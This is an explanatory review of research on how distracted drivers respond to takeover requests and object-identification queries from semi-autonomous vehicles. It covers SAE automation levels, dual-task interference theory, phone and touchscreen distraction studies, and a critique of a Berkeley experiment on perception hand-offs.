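# Why distracted drivers respond unreliably when a semi-autonomous vehicle hands over control or asks what is on the road

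## What drivers are asked to do when automation hands over, and how their response is measured

A semi-autonomous vehicle is a car or truck whose software steers, brakes and accelerates for some or all of a journey but relies on a person when it reaches its limits. Those limits include a lane blocked by roadworks, a failed sensor, heavy rain, or an object that the cameras detect but the software cannot identify. The person then has a few seconds to respond, and may well have been reading messages or watching a video until that moment. Researchers use the terms distractor task and non-driving-related task (NDRT) for any activity unrelated to driving that competes for the driver's attention. Distractor tasks tend to make the response slower and more often wrong, and a study that measures only one of these effects can miss the other.

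### What each level of automation expects of the driver

The usual terms for driving automation come from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, which defines six levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Levels 2 to 4 matter most here. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed together, but the driver must supervise throughout. *Levels of Automation*, a plain-language summary from the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes this as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3, the system drives and the driver may look away, but must take over on request. At Level 4, the system needs no driver within its set conditions, such as a mapped part of one city. The SAE chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout, gives an example of each: lane centring combined with adaptive cruise control for Level 2, a "traffic jam chauffeur" for Level 3 and a local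 driverless taxi for Level 4.

A car's automation level depends on the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 3 in a motorway queue and at Level 2 once the queue clears. The level also describes the role that the design assigns to the person, whatever the person actually does. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on, who still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. A distractor task such as watching a film therefore neglects the driver's role at Level 2 but is an intended use of the system at Level 3. Under UN Regulation 171, the Level 2 rules published on EUR-Lex, the Level 2 driver remains responsible.

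UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, calls a takeover request (the signal telling the driver to resume driving) a "transition demand". According to a summary on MarkLines, an automotive industry site, when the system issues one, any built-in display that the driver was using for something else must switch off, and the vehicle must be able to stop by itself if the driver does not respond. The regulation also requires the system to monitor whether the driver is available. *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026) reported that China's mandatory standard GB 44721-2026, planned to apply from July 2027, has a similar requirement for Level 3. But availability is a modest condition, because a driver can be awake, upright and facing forward and still misread the road.

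Level 4 automation does not require people to take over. According to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*, the 2021 revision of J3016 still allows for some alerts to people inside a Level 4 vehicle, and it added terms for people who support a vehicle remotely.

### Two kinds of hand-off

Suppose a car is driving itself towards a junction where a branch hides half of a stop sign. The cameras detect something red on a post, but the software cannot classify it confidently enough to act.

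When a car cannot identify a partly hidden stop sign, one design issues a takeover request. The driver puts hands on the wheel and a foot on the brake, sees the sign and stops the car. In the other design, the car stays in control and displays a question asking what the object is. The driver answers "stop sign", and the car brakes. *Modeling and Influencing Human Attentiveness in Autonomy-to-Human Perception Hand-offs*, a technical report by Pant, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues from the University of California, Berkeley, named the second design the perception hand-off and used the stop sign example to illustrate it.

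The argument for asking drivers what is on the road, instead of handing them control, is that a person who has not been driving may have a less complete picture of the surroundings than the vehicle has. Giving that person the whole task can lead to sudden manoeuvres. It may be safer to ask only for the one judgement the software can't make and let the vehicle keep driving.

Mistakes are harder to correct in a perception hand-off than after a takeover. A driver who has taken over and misjudged the sign can still brake a second later, when the branch no longer blocks the view. In a perception hand-off, the vehicle acts on the driver's answer, and a wrong label can lead it to carry out the wrong manoeuvre smoothly. The person answering does not have to be in the car. In remote assistance, someone at another location gives a driverless vehicle information or advice.

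### From signal to action

Researchers divide the response into steps in different ways. *PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022), which describes a standard simulator procedure for judging takeovers, uses four: perception, awareness, decision and action. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* has a separate step for returning the hands to the wheel and the feet to the pedals. For the driver approaching the hidden stop sign, the full sequence goes roughly like this.

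The driver first has to notice the signal, which may be a tone, a light, a vibration in the seat or some mixture of them. The driver then has to leave the distractor task by putting the phone down and dropping the half-written sentence, which may take longer. After looking up at the road, the driver has to recognise what is there. This requires rebuilding situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the vehicle, what it means and what is likely to happen next. At the junction, the driver has to see the red shape behind the leaves, understand that it applies to this lane, and expect that traffic on the crossing road will not slow down. Only then can the driver choose sensibly between braking gently and braking hard, a choice that also depends on how close the van behind is. The last step is to press the brake.

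Schömig and colleagues allow that some of these processes may run in parallel rather than in order, and a driver can easily grab the wheel while still working out what the problem is. Physical readiness is a poor guide to the other processes. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers and noted evidence that the time drivers need to get physically ready changes little between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex.

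A takeover continues after the driver first touches the brake. *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* describes drivers going through stages of no control and overshoot before their steering becomes stable. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, pooled data from two simulator studies and found that speed and weaving settled eight to ten seconds after the takeover. The warnings in the literature they reviewed came six seconds ahead on average, so drivers in such studies would have to deal with the hazard before their control of the car had settled.

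A perception hand-off leaves out the end of this sequence, so the driver does not retake the controls, choose a manoeuvre or go through a period of unsteady steering. Recognition also involves less, because the driver can name a sign without knowing about the van behind. But the driver still has to notice the question, leave the distractor task, look, recognise the object, pick an answer and give it. A distractor task can therefore affect noticing and recognising in the same ways as in a takeover.

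### Measuring speed

The general measure is response time, the interval between a signal or question and the person's response. It is easy to record for a perception hand-off because the answer is a single event, such as a key press.

Takeover time is harder to define. ISO 21959:2020, the international standard, measures it from the takeover request to the start of manual driving, but Liang and colleagues found that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some use the first visible sign of physical re-engagement, such as hands returning to the wheel. Others, including Liang and colleagues, use the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10% of its travel. Schömig and colleagues use the same two thresholds and did not count putting hands on the wheel as taking over. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and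 interpretable lane-change decisions* sets the brake threshold at 5% and includes the time the car takes to become stable. Two laboratories could therefore report quite different takeover times for the same driver. At Level 2 there may be no takeover request, so timing has to start at the critical event, such as when an obstacle comes into view.

A takeover time means little without the time budget, the time between the request and the moment by which the driver must have acted. (Some authors call it the lead time.) The simplest calculation is distance divided by speed. In the test by Schömig and colleagues the car travels at 100 km/h and the request comes 221 metres before a barrier, which gives 8 seconds to impact. The driver cannot use all 8. If hard braking from that speed takes about 48 metres, a driver who means to stop in the lane has to start a little over 6 seconds after the request.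 Liang and colleagues call the time left over once the driver has responded the takeover buffer:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The same driver with the same takeover time can thus be comfortable on one road and in serious trouble on another.

### Measuring correctness

The obvious measure for a perception hand-off is the share of questions the driver answers with the right label before the deadline. Wrong answers and missing answers both lower that share, but when the driver gives no answer, the vehicle can at least respond cautiously.

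A takeover has no single correct response, so researchers measure how well the driver controls the car afterwards. *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020) separates takeover timeliness from takeover quality, and includes acceleration, drift within the lane, crashes and time to collision (how long until impact if nothing changes) under quality. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover outcomes in use and no generally accepted criterion. The indicators can also conflict. A driver who brakes abruptly may score well by keeping a long time to collision, but give everyone in the car an unpleasant jolt.

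A driver can control the car well and still make the wrong decision. In four of the twelve situations in the test by Schömig and colleagues, the request arrives but nothing blocks the driver's lane, so no lane change is necessary. A driver who changes lanes in these situations has misread the scene, even if the manoeuvre is smooth.

The stop sign example shows why neither response time nor accuracy is an adequate measure on its own. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, is 60 metres from the stop line when the question appears, and needs 30 metres to stop without harsh braking. The driver then has about 2.2 seconds to answer. One driver glances up and answers "advertising board" after 0.9 seconds, and the car drives through the junction. Another looks carefully and correctly answers "stop sign" after 3.8 seconds, when the car is about 7 metres from the line and can no longer stop before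 it. Ranking by average response time would favour the first driver, and ranking by correct answers with no deadline would favour the second, although the car failed to stop at the line in both cases.

Schömig and colleagues also included takeovers in which the quickest response, swerving at once, is wrong. A barrier blocks the driver's lane, and another car is approaching in the lane the driver needs, 20 metres behind and 13 km/h faster. The driver has to brake, let the other car pass and then move over, but can only know this by looking in the mirror. A driver who takes 7 seconds to work this out has about 27 metres left, which is not enough to stop.

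Experiments have found that takeover time can improve while takeover quality gets worse. Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either 5 or 7 seconds' warning of a hazard. Drivers given 5 seconds reacted faster but took over less well, according to *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (2018). Gruden and colleagues describe an earlier study in which some drivers pressed the brake, which is enough to count as a response when measuring takeover time, but did nothing else to avoid the collision.

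### How a dual-task experiment isolates the effect of distraction

None of these measures alone shows that distraction is to blame. A driver who takes 1.7 seconds to name a sign may be distracted or may just be slow. A dual-task experiment separates these possibilities by comparing how people perform a task alone with how they perform it while doing a second task. In the most useful version, the same people are tested both ways. Suppose a driver identifies signs in 1.2 seconds on average, with 19 out of 20 correct, and then in 1.7 seconds, with 16 out of 20 correct, while also doing mental arithmetic. The difference, half a second and three extra errors, is the dual-task cost. Because each driver is compared with themselves, differences in speed between drivers matter little.

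The order of the conditions matters. If every participant did the arithmetic in the second half, practice with the signs would make it seem less disruptive than it is, or tiredness would make it seem more disruptive. Experimenters therefore have half of the participants start with the arithmetic and half without it, or they switch repeatedly between the two conditions.

The comparison has to include both speed and accuracy, since people can trade one for the other. A driver who answers as fast as before but guesses more is still performing worse. The experimenter also has to monitor the second task. A driver who gives up on the arithmetic will respond to the signs as well as before, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that arithmetic is harmless.

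Some studies that use a distractor task are not dual-task experiments in this sense. Schömig and colleagues compare warning displays among equally distracted drivers. Before every request, all drivers search a screen low in the centre console for the one circle slightly larger than the rest, which takes their eyes completely off the road. The study can show which display works better, but it cannot measure how distraction affected the drivers' responses because it has no undistracted condition.

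In ordinary driving, a distracted driver drives and does the other task at the same time. A Level 3 driver who is watching a film is not driving, and is supposed to stop watching when the takeover request comes. The experiment therefore mostly measures how much switching tasks impairs the driver's response, since the driver has to leave one task and catch up on a road they have not been following.

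## Driving with a second task: experiments on delay and missed objects

Ordinary driving involves no handover, so experimenters can set two small tasks a fraction of a second apart and measure how much the first slows the second. In *Central Interference in Driving*, Levy, Pashler and Boer (2006) did this with one of a driver's most practised responses, braking when the car in front brakes.

### Braking while making an easy choice

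Forty students followed another car in a simulator with a large screen, a steering wheel and pedals. They had to brake as soon as its brake lights came on, even if there was room to slow down gradually. Now and then, either a light flashed in the lead car's rear window or a tone sounded, once or twice, and the driver had to report the number by pressing a key on the steering wheel or by saying "one" or "two".

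The experimenters varied the time between the start of one signal and the start of the next, called the stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA). *'Hands free' isn't mind free* (2006), an announcement from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that drivers braked 174 milliseconds (ms) later when the two signals came together than when they came 350 ms apart. A car at 65 mph covers 16 feet, or about 5 metres, in 174 ms. The choice about the flash or tone slowed only a little as the gap shrank. Psychologists use the term "psychological refractory period effect" for this slowing of the later response as the signals move closer together.

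Hibberd, Jamson and Carsten (2012), in *The existence and impact of the Psychological Refractory Period effect*, repeated the experiment with 48 drivers and eight gaps between 0 and 1,000 ms. The drivers distinguished between two colours on the dashboard, two tones or two strengths of vibration in the steering wheel. Braking took longest, 1,096 ms on average, when the signals came at the same time. It got quicker as the gap widened to 350 ms, then levelled off. The delay across that range was again 174 ms.

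That figure compares a short gap with a longer one, so it does not exactly measure how much the extra task slows braking. On average across all the gaps, drivers in Leeds unexpectedly braked as fast with the extra task as without it, and at gaps of 450 ms or more they braked faster. Hibberd and colleagues suspect an artefact, because half of the in-car signals preceded a braking event and so worked as a warning. An incoming text message does not warn drivers that they are about to need the brakes.

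### Why the brake has to wait

The usual explanation is the central bottleneck theory, which Pashler set out in detail in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (1994). It divides each task into perceiving a signal, choosing a response and acting on the choice. People can choose a response to one signal while perceiving another or carrying out an earlier response, but they can choose only one response at a time. Pashler compares this to a bank with a single teller, where anyone who arrives just behind a slow customer has to wait.

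Suppose a tone sounds just before the lead car's brake lights come on. The driver hears the tone and starts choosing whether to say "one" or "two". While still choosing, the driver sees the brake lights but can't choose to brake until the answer about the tone is settled. The driver then chooses to brake, perhaps while still saying "two", and moves their foot.

The same account fits into one formula. Write A, B and C for the time taken to perceive, to choose and to act, with 1 for the tone task and 2 for braking. The braking time, counted from the moment the brake lights come on, is

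RT2 = max(A1 + B1 − SOA, A2) + B2 + C2

The driver can start choosing to brake only after both choosing an answer about the tone (at A1 + B1 − SOA) and seeing the brake lights (at A2). The "max" is the later of these two times.

Suppose perceiving either signal takes 100 ms, choosing either response takes 150 ms and pressing the brake takes 150 ms, and the brake lights come on 50 ms after the tone. Measured from when the lights come on, the driver has seen them by 100 ms but cannot begin choosing a response to them until 100 + 150 − 50 = 200 ms, after choosing a response to the tone. Braking therefore takes 200 + 150 + 150 = 500 ms, which is 100 ms longer than the 100 + 150 + 150 = 400 ms it would take without the tone.

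With these times, braking takes 550 ms if both signals come together, and the delay disappears once the gap reaches 150 ms. If the choice about the tone is harder and takes 250 ms instead of 150, braking at the 50 ms gap slows by the same 100 ms, from 500 to 600 ms. If dirt on the brake lights makes them take 150 ms to perceive instead of 100, an undistracted driver slows from 400 to 450 ms. But a distracted driver at the 50 ms gap still takes 500 ms, because the extra 50 ms falls during time the driver would have spent waiting for the choice about the tone to finish.

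Pashler also considered whether an extra signal slows people by startling them or leaving them unsure when the next will come. In laboratory tasks that required a choice, people were still slowed when the gap between the signals was the same on every trial, but very little when they could ignore the earlier signal. The delay therefore comes mainly from having to respond to the earlier signal.

The strict queue is probably too simple. If the driver's wait always ended at a gap of exactly 350 ms, then by the formula, braking would be 350 ms slower at a gap of zero, twice the measured delay. Perceiving and choosing take longer on some trials than on others, which would smooth out the average. Alternatively, people may divide a limited capacity between the two choices and make both more slowly, whereas a bottleneck should delay only the later response.

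Abbas-Zadeh, Hossein-Zadeh and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Dual-Task Interference in a Simulated Driving Environment*, had 20 people steer a simulated car between traffic cones in the next lane and judge whether a picture showed a face or a scene. The two tasks came between 30 and 600 ms apart, in either order. At short gaps, the picture task slowed even when it came first, which a strict bottleneck doesn't predict, but the lane change did not slow when it came first. The researchers then fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to decide. The best fit was a hybrid of the two theories, in which people at short gaps gathered evidence more slowly, as if the tasks shared capacity, and were also delayed outside the decision, as if one task waited for the other.

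Earlier work cited in *Multitasking During Simulated Car Driving* (Wechsler, Drescher and colleagues, 2018) found that braking was still delayed when drivers were encouraged to ignore the other task and give priority to braking. This suggests that the delay is not only a result of instructions like those used by Hibberd and colleagues, who asked drivers to respond to the signals in the order they came, although a sensible driver on a real road would brake first and answer later.

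How long such interference lasts depends on what the driver is doing. After a single easy choice, it lasts less than half a second. *Multitasking*, a later paper, describes experiments that resembled everyday driving. Drivers handled a changing mix of extra tasks, and the effects on braking lasted up to 11.5 seconds. A central bottleneck cannot explain effects that last this long. Switching between different kinds of task, which drivers must also do in a takeover, may be part of the reason.

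### From late responses to missed objects

A driver who is held up by another task responds late to a signal that stays in view, but may still respond correctly. If the signal disappears, the driver may have nothing left to respond to. *Dual task interference on early perceptual processing* describes laboratory versions of this, in which an irrelevant image quickly replaces the second signal and people become less accurate as well as slower. Something similar could happen on a road when a pedestrian steps behind a van.

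In *Driven to Distraction*, Strayer and Johnston (2001) had 48 students use a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target that flashed red or green every 10 to 20 seconds. When it flashed red, they had to press a "brake button" as fast as possible. One group talked on a handheld phone, another talked on a hands-free phone, and a third listened to the radio. Misses were rare, but the phone users missed more than twice as many red flashes while talking as while doing the joystick task alone, and they reacted more slowly to those they did see. Handheld and hands-free phones impaired performance equally, which is evidence against the idea that holding the phone causes the problem.

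Listening to the radio or an audiobook did no measurable harm. The 16 students who scored at least 90% on a later test of the audiobook missed 1.7% of the signals without it and 2.6% with it, a difference that could be chance, and their reaction times were almost identical. In a further experiment, students either repeated words they heard over the phone or answered each with a new word starting with its last letter ("molar", then perhaps "robot"). Only thinking up words clearly worsened their tracking, and it did so most on the difficult course. This fits Pashler's view that the bottleneck covers choosing responses and probably retrieving things from memory too. It doesn't explain why the phone users were also slower during the parts of the conversation when they were only listening.

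People might cope better with a second task when driving than when using a joystick, because they have practised driving for years. Strayer, Drews and Johnston (2003) therefore used a realistic simulator with the dashboard and controls of a Ford saloon in *Cell Phone-Induced Failures of Visual Attention During Simulated Driving*. Drivers followed a car that braked 32 times on each run, while either talking on a hands-free phone about a subject they liked or not talking. On a nearly empty motorway, average braking time was 928 ms without conversation and 957 ms with it, a difference that could be due to chance. With a stream of traffic in the next lane, conversation raised it from 933 to 1,112 ms. Three drivers ran into the back of the lead car, all while talking in the heavier traffic.

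The team then tested whether drivers on the phone see what they look at. Twenty students drove through a simulated suburb lined with billboards while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, and then took a surprise memory test. They had looked at a similar share of the billboards with the phone (62%) and without it (66%), and for about as long. Yet they recognised only 24% of the billboards they had looked at while on the phone, compared with 50% of those they had looked at while driving without talking.

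A driver who can't remember a billboard may still have recognised it at the time and then forgotten it. *Visual attention*, a review of attention research, describes a related effect called the attentional blink, in which people seem to recognise an object but cannot store it in memory while they are still storing another. Strayer and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with a test that doesn't depend on conscious recollection. Thirty students did the joystick task while words flashed up on the target, and later named words as they slowly emerged from behind a mask of dots. People name a word sooner if they have attended to it before. New words took 3,252 ms, words from the phone condition 3,176 ms and words from the undistracted condition 3,114 ms. So the phone users had taken in something of the words they saw, but this sped up their naming only about half as much as in the undistracted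 condition.

Drivers might also sensibly ignore advertising when they are busy. Strayer and colleagues reply that the phone also slowed responses to brake lights, which are clearly relevant to driving. That is a fair reply, but delayed braking responses and poorer memory for billboards don't tell us what share of important objects drivers misidentify. The Berkeley experiment on perception hand-offs comes closer to measuring this because it had people identify road objects while distracted.

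### Whether a spoken task interferes less than a visual one

According to Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, people have several separate supplies of mental capacity, for instance for seeing and hearing, or for responding by hand and by voice. Two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same supply. Driving is mostly visual, spatial and manual, so a task that a driver hears and answers aloud, such as a phone call, should interfere much less than one that requires looking at a screen and pressing a button. Under the central bottleneck theory, both tasks should delay braking equally if perceiving the signal and choosing the answer take as long in one task as in the other.

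In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, drivers braked just as late after hearing a tone and answering aloud as after seeing a flash and pressing a key, which supports the bottleneck explanation. The results from Hibberd and colleagues are more mixed. The table gives their delays, calculated as the average braking time when both signals came together minus the average when they came 350 ms apart.

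| Signal in the car | Driver's answer | Braking delay |
|---|---|---|
| Colour on the dashboard | Pressing a paddle | 291 ms |
| Colour on the dashboard | Speaking | 223 ms |
| Tone | Pressing a paddle | 257 ms |
| Tone | Speaking | 96 ms |
| Vibration in the wheel | Pressing a paddle | 163 ms |
| Vibration in the wheel | Speaking | 95 ms |

These delays follow the pattern Wickens's theory predicts, with the visual and manual task at one end and the spoken answers to tones and vibrations near the other. But each group had only eight drivers, and a statistical test did not show that the delay depended on the kind of task. (The six delays average 188 ms, slightly more than Hibberd and colleagues' overall figure.) The clear result was that drivers braked more slowly after a colour than after a tone or a vibration at every gap, even a full second, which a queue that clears within 350 ms cannot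 explain.

The phone studies are hard to reconcile with Wickens's theory because a hands-free call uses the ears and voice and should leave the eyes free. Strayer and colleagues make this argument from the billboard results. The type of listening also matters. Strayer, Cooper and Turrill rated common in-car activities by mental load for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. They rated listening to the radio low and phone conversations and speech-to-text systems much higher, although all involve sound.

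Both theories may apply. Pashler notes that when two tasks both require difficult perceptual judgements, they also interfere in a separate way, which does depend on whether the signals share a sense and affects accuracy more than speed. A driver squinting at a half-hidden sign after reading a message could therefore both choose late and see the sign less well. For a driver on a hands-free call, delay would be the more likely problem, but the billboard results suggest that recognition could suffer too.

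### Whether hands-free calls cause crashes

A persistent objection to the simulator results is that studies on real roads have not always found more crashes during hands-free calls, even though crashes should increase if conversation slows braking by nearly a fifth in traffic.

Strayer and Johnston discuss a 1997 study in which Redelmeier and Tibshirani examined the phone records of 699 people involved in collisions. Phone use was associated with a fourfold increase in the likelihood of a crash, and hands-free phones showed no reliable advantage. Strayer and Johnston caution that the association might not be causal, since agitated drivers might be more likely both to make a call and to drive badly. They give this as their reason for doing experiments.

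Drivers can also compensate in advance for a slower response. In the heavier traffic simulated by Strayer and colleagues, drivers kept an average of 29.3 metres behind the lead car while on the phone and 25.8 metres otherwise. At 65 mph a car travels about 5.2 metres during a delay of 179 ms, so the extra 3.5 metres would cover roughly two-thirds of that distance. People can postpone a call until traffic is light, a condition in which the measured delay was too small to distinguish from chance. Strayer has also described a small percentage of people, "supertaskers", who show no interference between phone use and driving. Crashes are rare enough that, with these factors present, a modest increase could easily go unnoticed.

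The objection is therefore a good argument against estimating crash rates directly from simulator results. It is a weaker argument against the finding that conversation delays responses, and it applies poorly to hand-offs. A takeover request or a question about an object comes when the software needs help, and the driver has not chosen the moment or the distance to the car in front.

### Tasks that take the eyes off the road

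The effects on driving are easier to see when the second task is visual. Wechsler and colleagues had 63 people aged 20 to 30 and 61 people aged 65 to 75 follow a car along a winding country road while typing three-digit numbers, answering questions such as what the arguments against a sugar tax are, and comparing petrol prices or traffic announcements with earlier ones. When a task took both gaze and attention away from the road, 78% of the older drivers and 40% of the younger ones strayed off the edge. Fifteen percent of the older drivers and none of the younger ones also crossed the median.

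The older group drove about 4 km/h slower on average, so they were not simply going too fast. The individual tasks can't be ranked reliably, because each came up at fixed points on the route and some of those points may have been on sharper bends. The participants had also not practised doing the tasks while driving. The gap between the age groups is more reliable, since everyone did the same tasks on the same road.

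Touchscreens bring this kind of distraction into ordinary cars, because a driver cannot find a flat button by feel. The University of Washington reported in *Drivers struggle to multitask when using dashboard touch screens, study finds* (2025) that drivers drifted more in their lane when they used a touchscreen. In the underlying study, *Touchscreens in Motion* by Shen, Hwang and colleagues (2025), sixteen people drove a simulated city route while tapping circles on a tablet to the right of the wheel. In some conditions they also heard a series of numbers and had to repeat either the latest number or the one from one or two steps earlier.

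In Shen and colleagues' experiment, drivers' average deviation from the centre of the lane rose by about 14%, from 0.355 metres without the touchscreen to 0.406 metres with it. The paper's headline figure is a 41.9% increase, which looks like a mistake. The standard deviation, which measures how much the drivers differed from one another, rose by that percentage, from 0.086 to 0.122 metres. In their discussion, the researchers quote these two numbers as if they were the deviations from the lane centre. The 14% increase is still statistically significant, but the researchers recorded everyone driving without the touchscreen first, so practice or tiredness could have contributed.

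Driving interfered with touchscreen use far more than the reverse. Drivers took 1,140 ms per tap on average, compared with 564 ms for a separate group of eight people who were not driving. The hardest memory task increased drivers' tap time by another 20% but did not change their steering, so measuring steering alone would have missed the task's effect. Shen and colleagues had told drivers to put safe driving first, and the drivers seem to have maintained their steering by tapping more slowly.

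Glances away from the road also became shorter, falling from 1,207 to 889 ms under the heaviest memory load, and the share lasting more than two seconds fell from 16.0% to 7.2%. Steering was no better, so Shen and colleagues reject the conclusion that the most heavily loaded drivers were the safest, even though those drivers had the smallest share of glances over the two-second limit that US guidelines recommend. The simulated streets had no other cars or pedestrians, so the experiment could not show what the drivers would have failed to notice.

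## Identifying road objects while distracted: the Berkeley experiment

In the technical report by Pant and colleagues, people watched a car drive itself and identified some of the objects on the road for it, sometimes while doing arithmetic. They answered by pressing a key, and the experiment measured the speed and correctness of each answer. It tested the kind of hand-off in which the vehicle keeps control and asks the person to identify an object.

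### The game

The pandemic ruled out laboratory sessions, so Pant and colleagues built a ten-minute browser game and recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Fifty-six people took part, and about 39 gave usable data.

Players looked down on a car travelling along a straight one-way road. A new object appeared every 10 seconds, never more than one at a time. The car avoided or collected some objects unaided. For others, it drew a box around the object and displayed the question "What is the boxed item?" The player then had 4 seconds to press Q, W or E, and an on-screen legend showed which kind of object each key stood for. Players could not steer or brake, and the car acted on a boxed object only after receiving an answer.

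The distractor task was mental arithmetic. A problem such as 67 − 59 appeared in a separate part of the screen, and the player had 5 seconds to solve it. The game switched the arithmetic on or off every 150 seconds, so ten minutes of play included two blocks with it and two without. Every player played under both conditions, so a slow keyboard or an old laptop affected both alike.

The objects came in sets of three. The car always asked about the third object in an environment query, a question whose answer it needed. In about two-thirds of the sets, it also asked about one of the first two objects in an attention query, which looked identical to the player. Under this design, each player encountered 60 objects and about 33 questions, roughly half of them with arithmetic.

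### What the arithmetic did to speed and accuracy

| | Without arithmetic | With arithmetic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response time | 1,807 ms (standard deviation 449) | 2,171 ms (standard deviation 520) | 364 ms slower |
| Correct answers | 96.6% (standard deviation 6.3 points) | 89.4% (standard deviation 13 points) | 7.2 points lower |

Pant and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as 7%, meaning 7 percentage points. But the failures, which affect a vehicle that acts on the answers, rose about threefold, from 3.4% to 10.6% of questions. With some 17 questions in each condition, the average player failed about 0.6 of them without the sums and 1.8 with them.

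A car at 108 km/h covers 30 metres a second, so it travels about 11 metres during the extra 364 ms of delay and about 65 metres in the 2,171 ms that a distracted player took to answer.

Players did not trade speed for accuracy, since the arithmetic made them worse at both.

Both differences are too large to attribute to chance. Pant and colleagues compared each player's two averages with a paired t-test, which divides the average change by its standard error (the uncertainty in that average). The result was 7.82 for response time and 3.91 for accuracy, and anything above about 2 is statistically significant. Cohen's d, a measure of effect size, was 0.72 for response time and 0.67 for accuracy, so each change was about seven-tenths of the usual spread between players.

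The same t-values imply a 95% confidence interval of about 270 to 458 ms for the delay and about 3.5 to 10.9 points for the loss of accuracy. The experiment therefore estimates the delay in this game fairly precisely. Its estimate of the loss of accuracy is much less precise, since the true loss could be anywhere from half to one and a half times the measured one.

The delay also seems to have been spread more evenly among players than the errors. If the changes in response time were normally distributed, about nine in ten players responded more slowly while doing the sums. Accuracy averaged 89.4%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. Since nobody can score above 100%, many players probably stayed close to perfect while a minority did badly, so the average driver may not be the right one to design for.

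Averages can hide a similar problem within one player's answers. A mean delay of 364 ms could mean that every answer came 364 ms late, or that 40% came 910 ms late and the rest were on time. At 108 km/h, a car travels 27 metres in 910 ms. The published results give only averages, so they don't show how the delays were distributed. The response times also probably leave out questions not answered within the 4-second limit. If so, the slowest responses are counted only as failures and don't add to the mean delay.

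A more serious gap is that Pant and colleagues do not separate players' wrong answers from questions that ran out of time. A missing answer gives the car a reason to be cautious, which a wrong answer does not. The rise from 3.4% to 10.6% could be mostly time-outs, mostly wrong labels, or some of each, and the danger on a road would depend on the mix.

### Which part of the response the arithmetic disturbed

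The sums could have interfered with several steps between the question appearing and the key going down.

The arithmetic also drew players' eyes away from the road, because the two were in different parts of the screen. A player reading "67 − 59" may not have noticed at once that a box had appeared around an object, and then had to look across, find the object and perhaps check the legend.

The delay could also arise when the player chooses an answer. Under the central bottleneck theory, a player who is halfway through a subtraction cannot choose a label until they finish or abandon it. Suppose a player spends 2 seconds of every 5 calculating. A question then has a 40% chance of arriving during a calculation, and when it does, the player needs another 1 second on average to finish. The mean delay would be 400 ms, close to the measured one. But a player who noticed each question a third of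 a second late, and could then choose a label without waiting, would have a similar average delay.

Players also used their hands for both tasks, typing the results of the sums and pressing Q, W or E, quite possibly on the same keyboard. Moving fingers from one set of keys to another takes time, and it can lead a player who has recognised an object correctly to hit the wrong key.

Memory demands may have added to this. Subtracting two-digit numbers requires holding intermediate results in mind, and remembering which letter stands for which object uses some of the same capacity. A player who forgets the letter must either take time to check the legend again or guess and risk a wrong answer.

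The experiment recorded only one event, at the end of all these steps, so the results don't show how much each step contributed. An eye tracker would show when the player first looked at the object. If players heard the sums and answered them aloud, their eyes and hands would be free, and the sums would occupy mainly choice and memory. A "not sure" key would show how often people guessed. Pant and colleagues used none of these, and they mention the lack of gaze tracking.

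In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), participants missed 3 takeover requests on a head-up display, which puts information in the driver's forward view, and 15 on a head-down display. Where the message appears therefore matters a good deal for whether a distracted driver notices it. But drivers could still be slow to react to requests they noticed. The slowest average reaction in the study, 3,421 ms, came with the head-up display, when drivers were entering a destination in a complex environment.

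### How much weight the result can bear

The game differs from a real car in ways that push the result in opposite directions.

Several features probably made the task too easy. Players saw the road from above, in a simple drawing, with one object on it and nothing else moving. They chose from a known set of labels. They also expected questions, which came about every 18 seconds on average, while the occupant of a capable automated car might go an hour without one. The players were busy, but they had not stopped following the road, as a person absorbed in a film might have.

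However, the sums had their own 5-second deadline. A player who ignored a sum for a few seconds might have lost it, whereas a driver can usually stop reading a message when the car asks for help and return to it later. This may have made the arithmetic harder to put aside than most of what people do in cars. The published results do not include arithmetic scores either, so it's unclear whether players prioritized the driving questions over the sums or the reverse.

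Participants might have been careless because a wrong label would not hurt anyone, but they were also being paid for a ten-minute job, so they may have tried harder than a drowsy driver on a motorway.

Seventeen of the 56 players, nearly a third, gave no usable data, and Pant and colleagues do not explain why. If some of them stopped answering once the sums appeared, the results leave out the people whom distraction affected most.

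Practice probably mattered less, because the conditions alternated across four blocks and both benefited from it. The condition that came first benefited a little less, but Pant and colleagues do not say which one it was.

The technical report is also inconsistent about the number of usable participants, giving 39 in one place and 40 in another. It reports a paired t-test with 39 degrees of freedom, which requires 40 people. The shorter version of the paper by Pant and colleagues gives 39 throughout.

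The report probably swapped two effect sizes in its analysis of variance, a test that splits the variation in response times between the arithmetic and the order of the questions. It gives the arithmetic an effect size of 0.02, which it calls small, despite a very large test statistic (F = 69.23), and the order an effect size of 0.34, which it calls large, despite a modest statistic (F = 3.67). Because both comparisons use the same people, the larger statistic should come with the larger effect size. Partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size, can be calculated from the reported figures as F/(F + 39), which gives about 0.64 for the arithmetic and 0.09 for the order.

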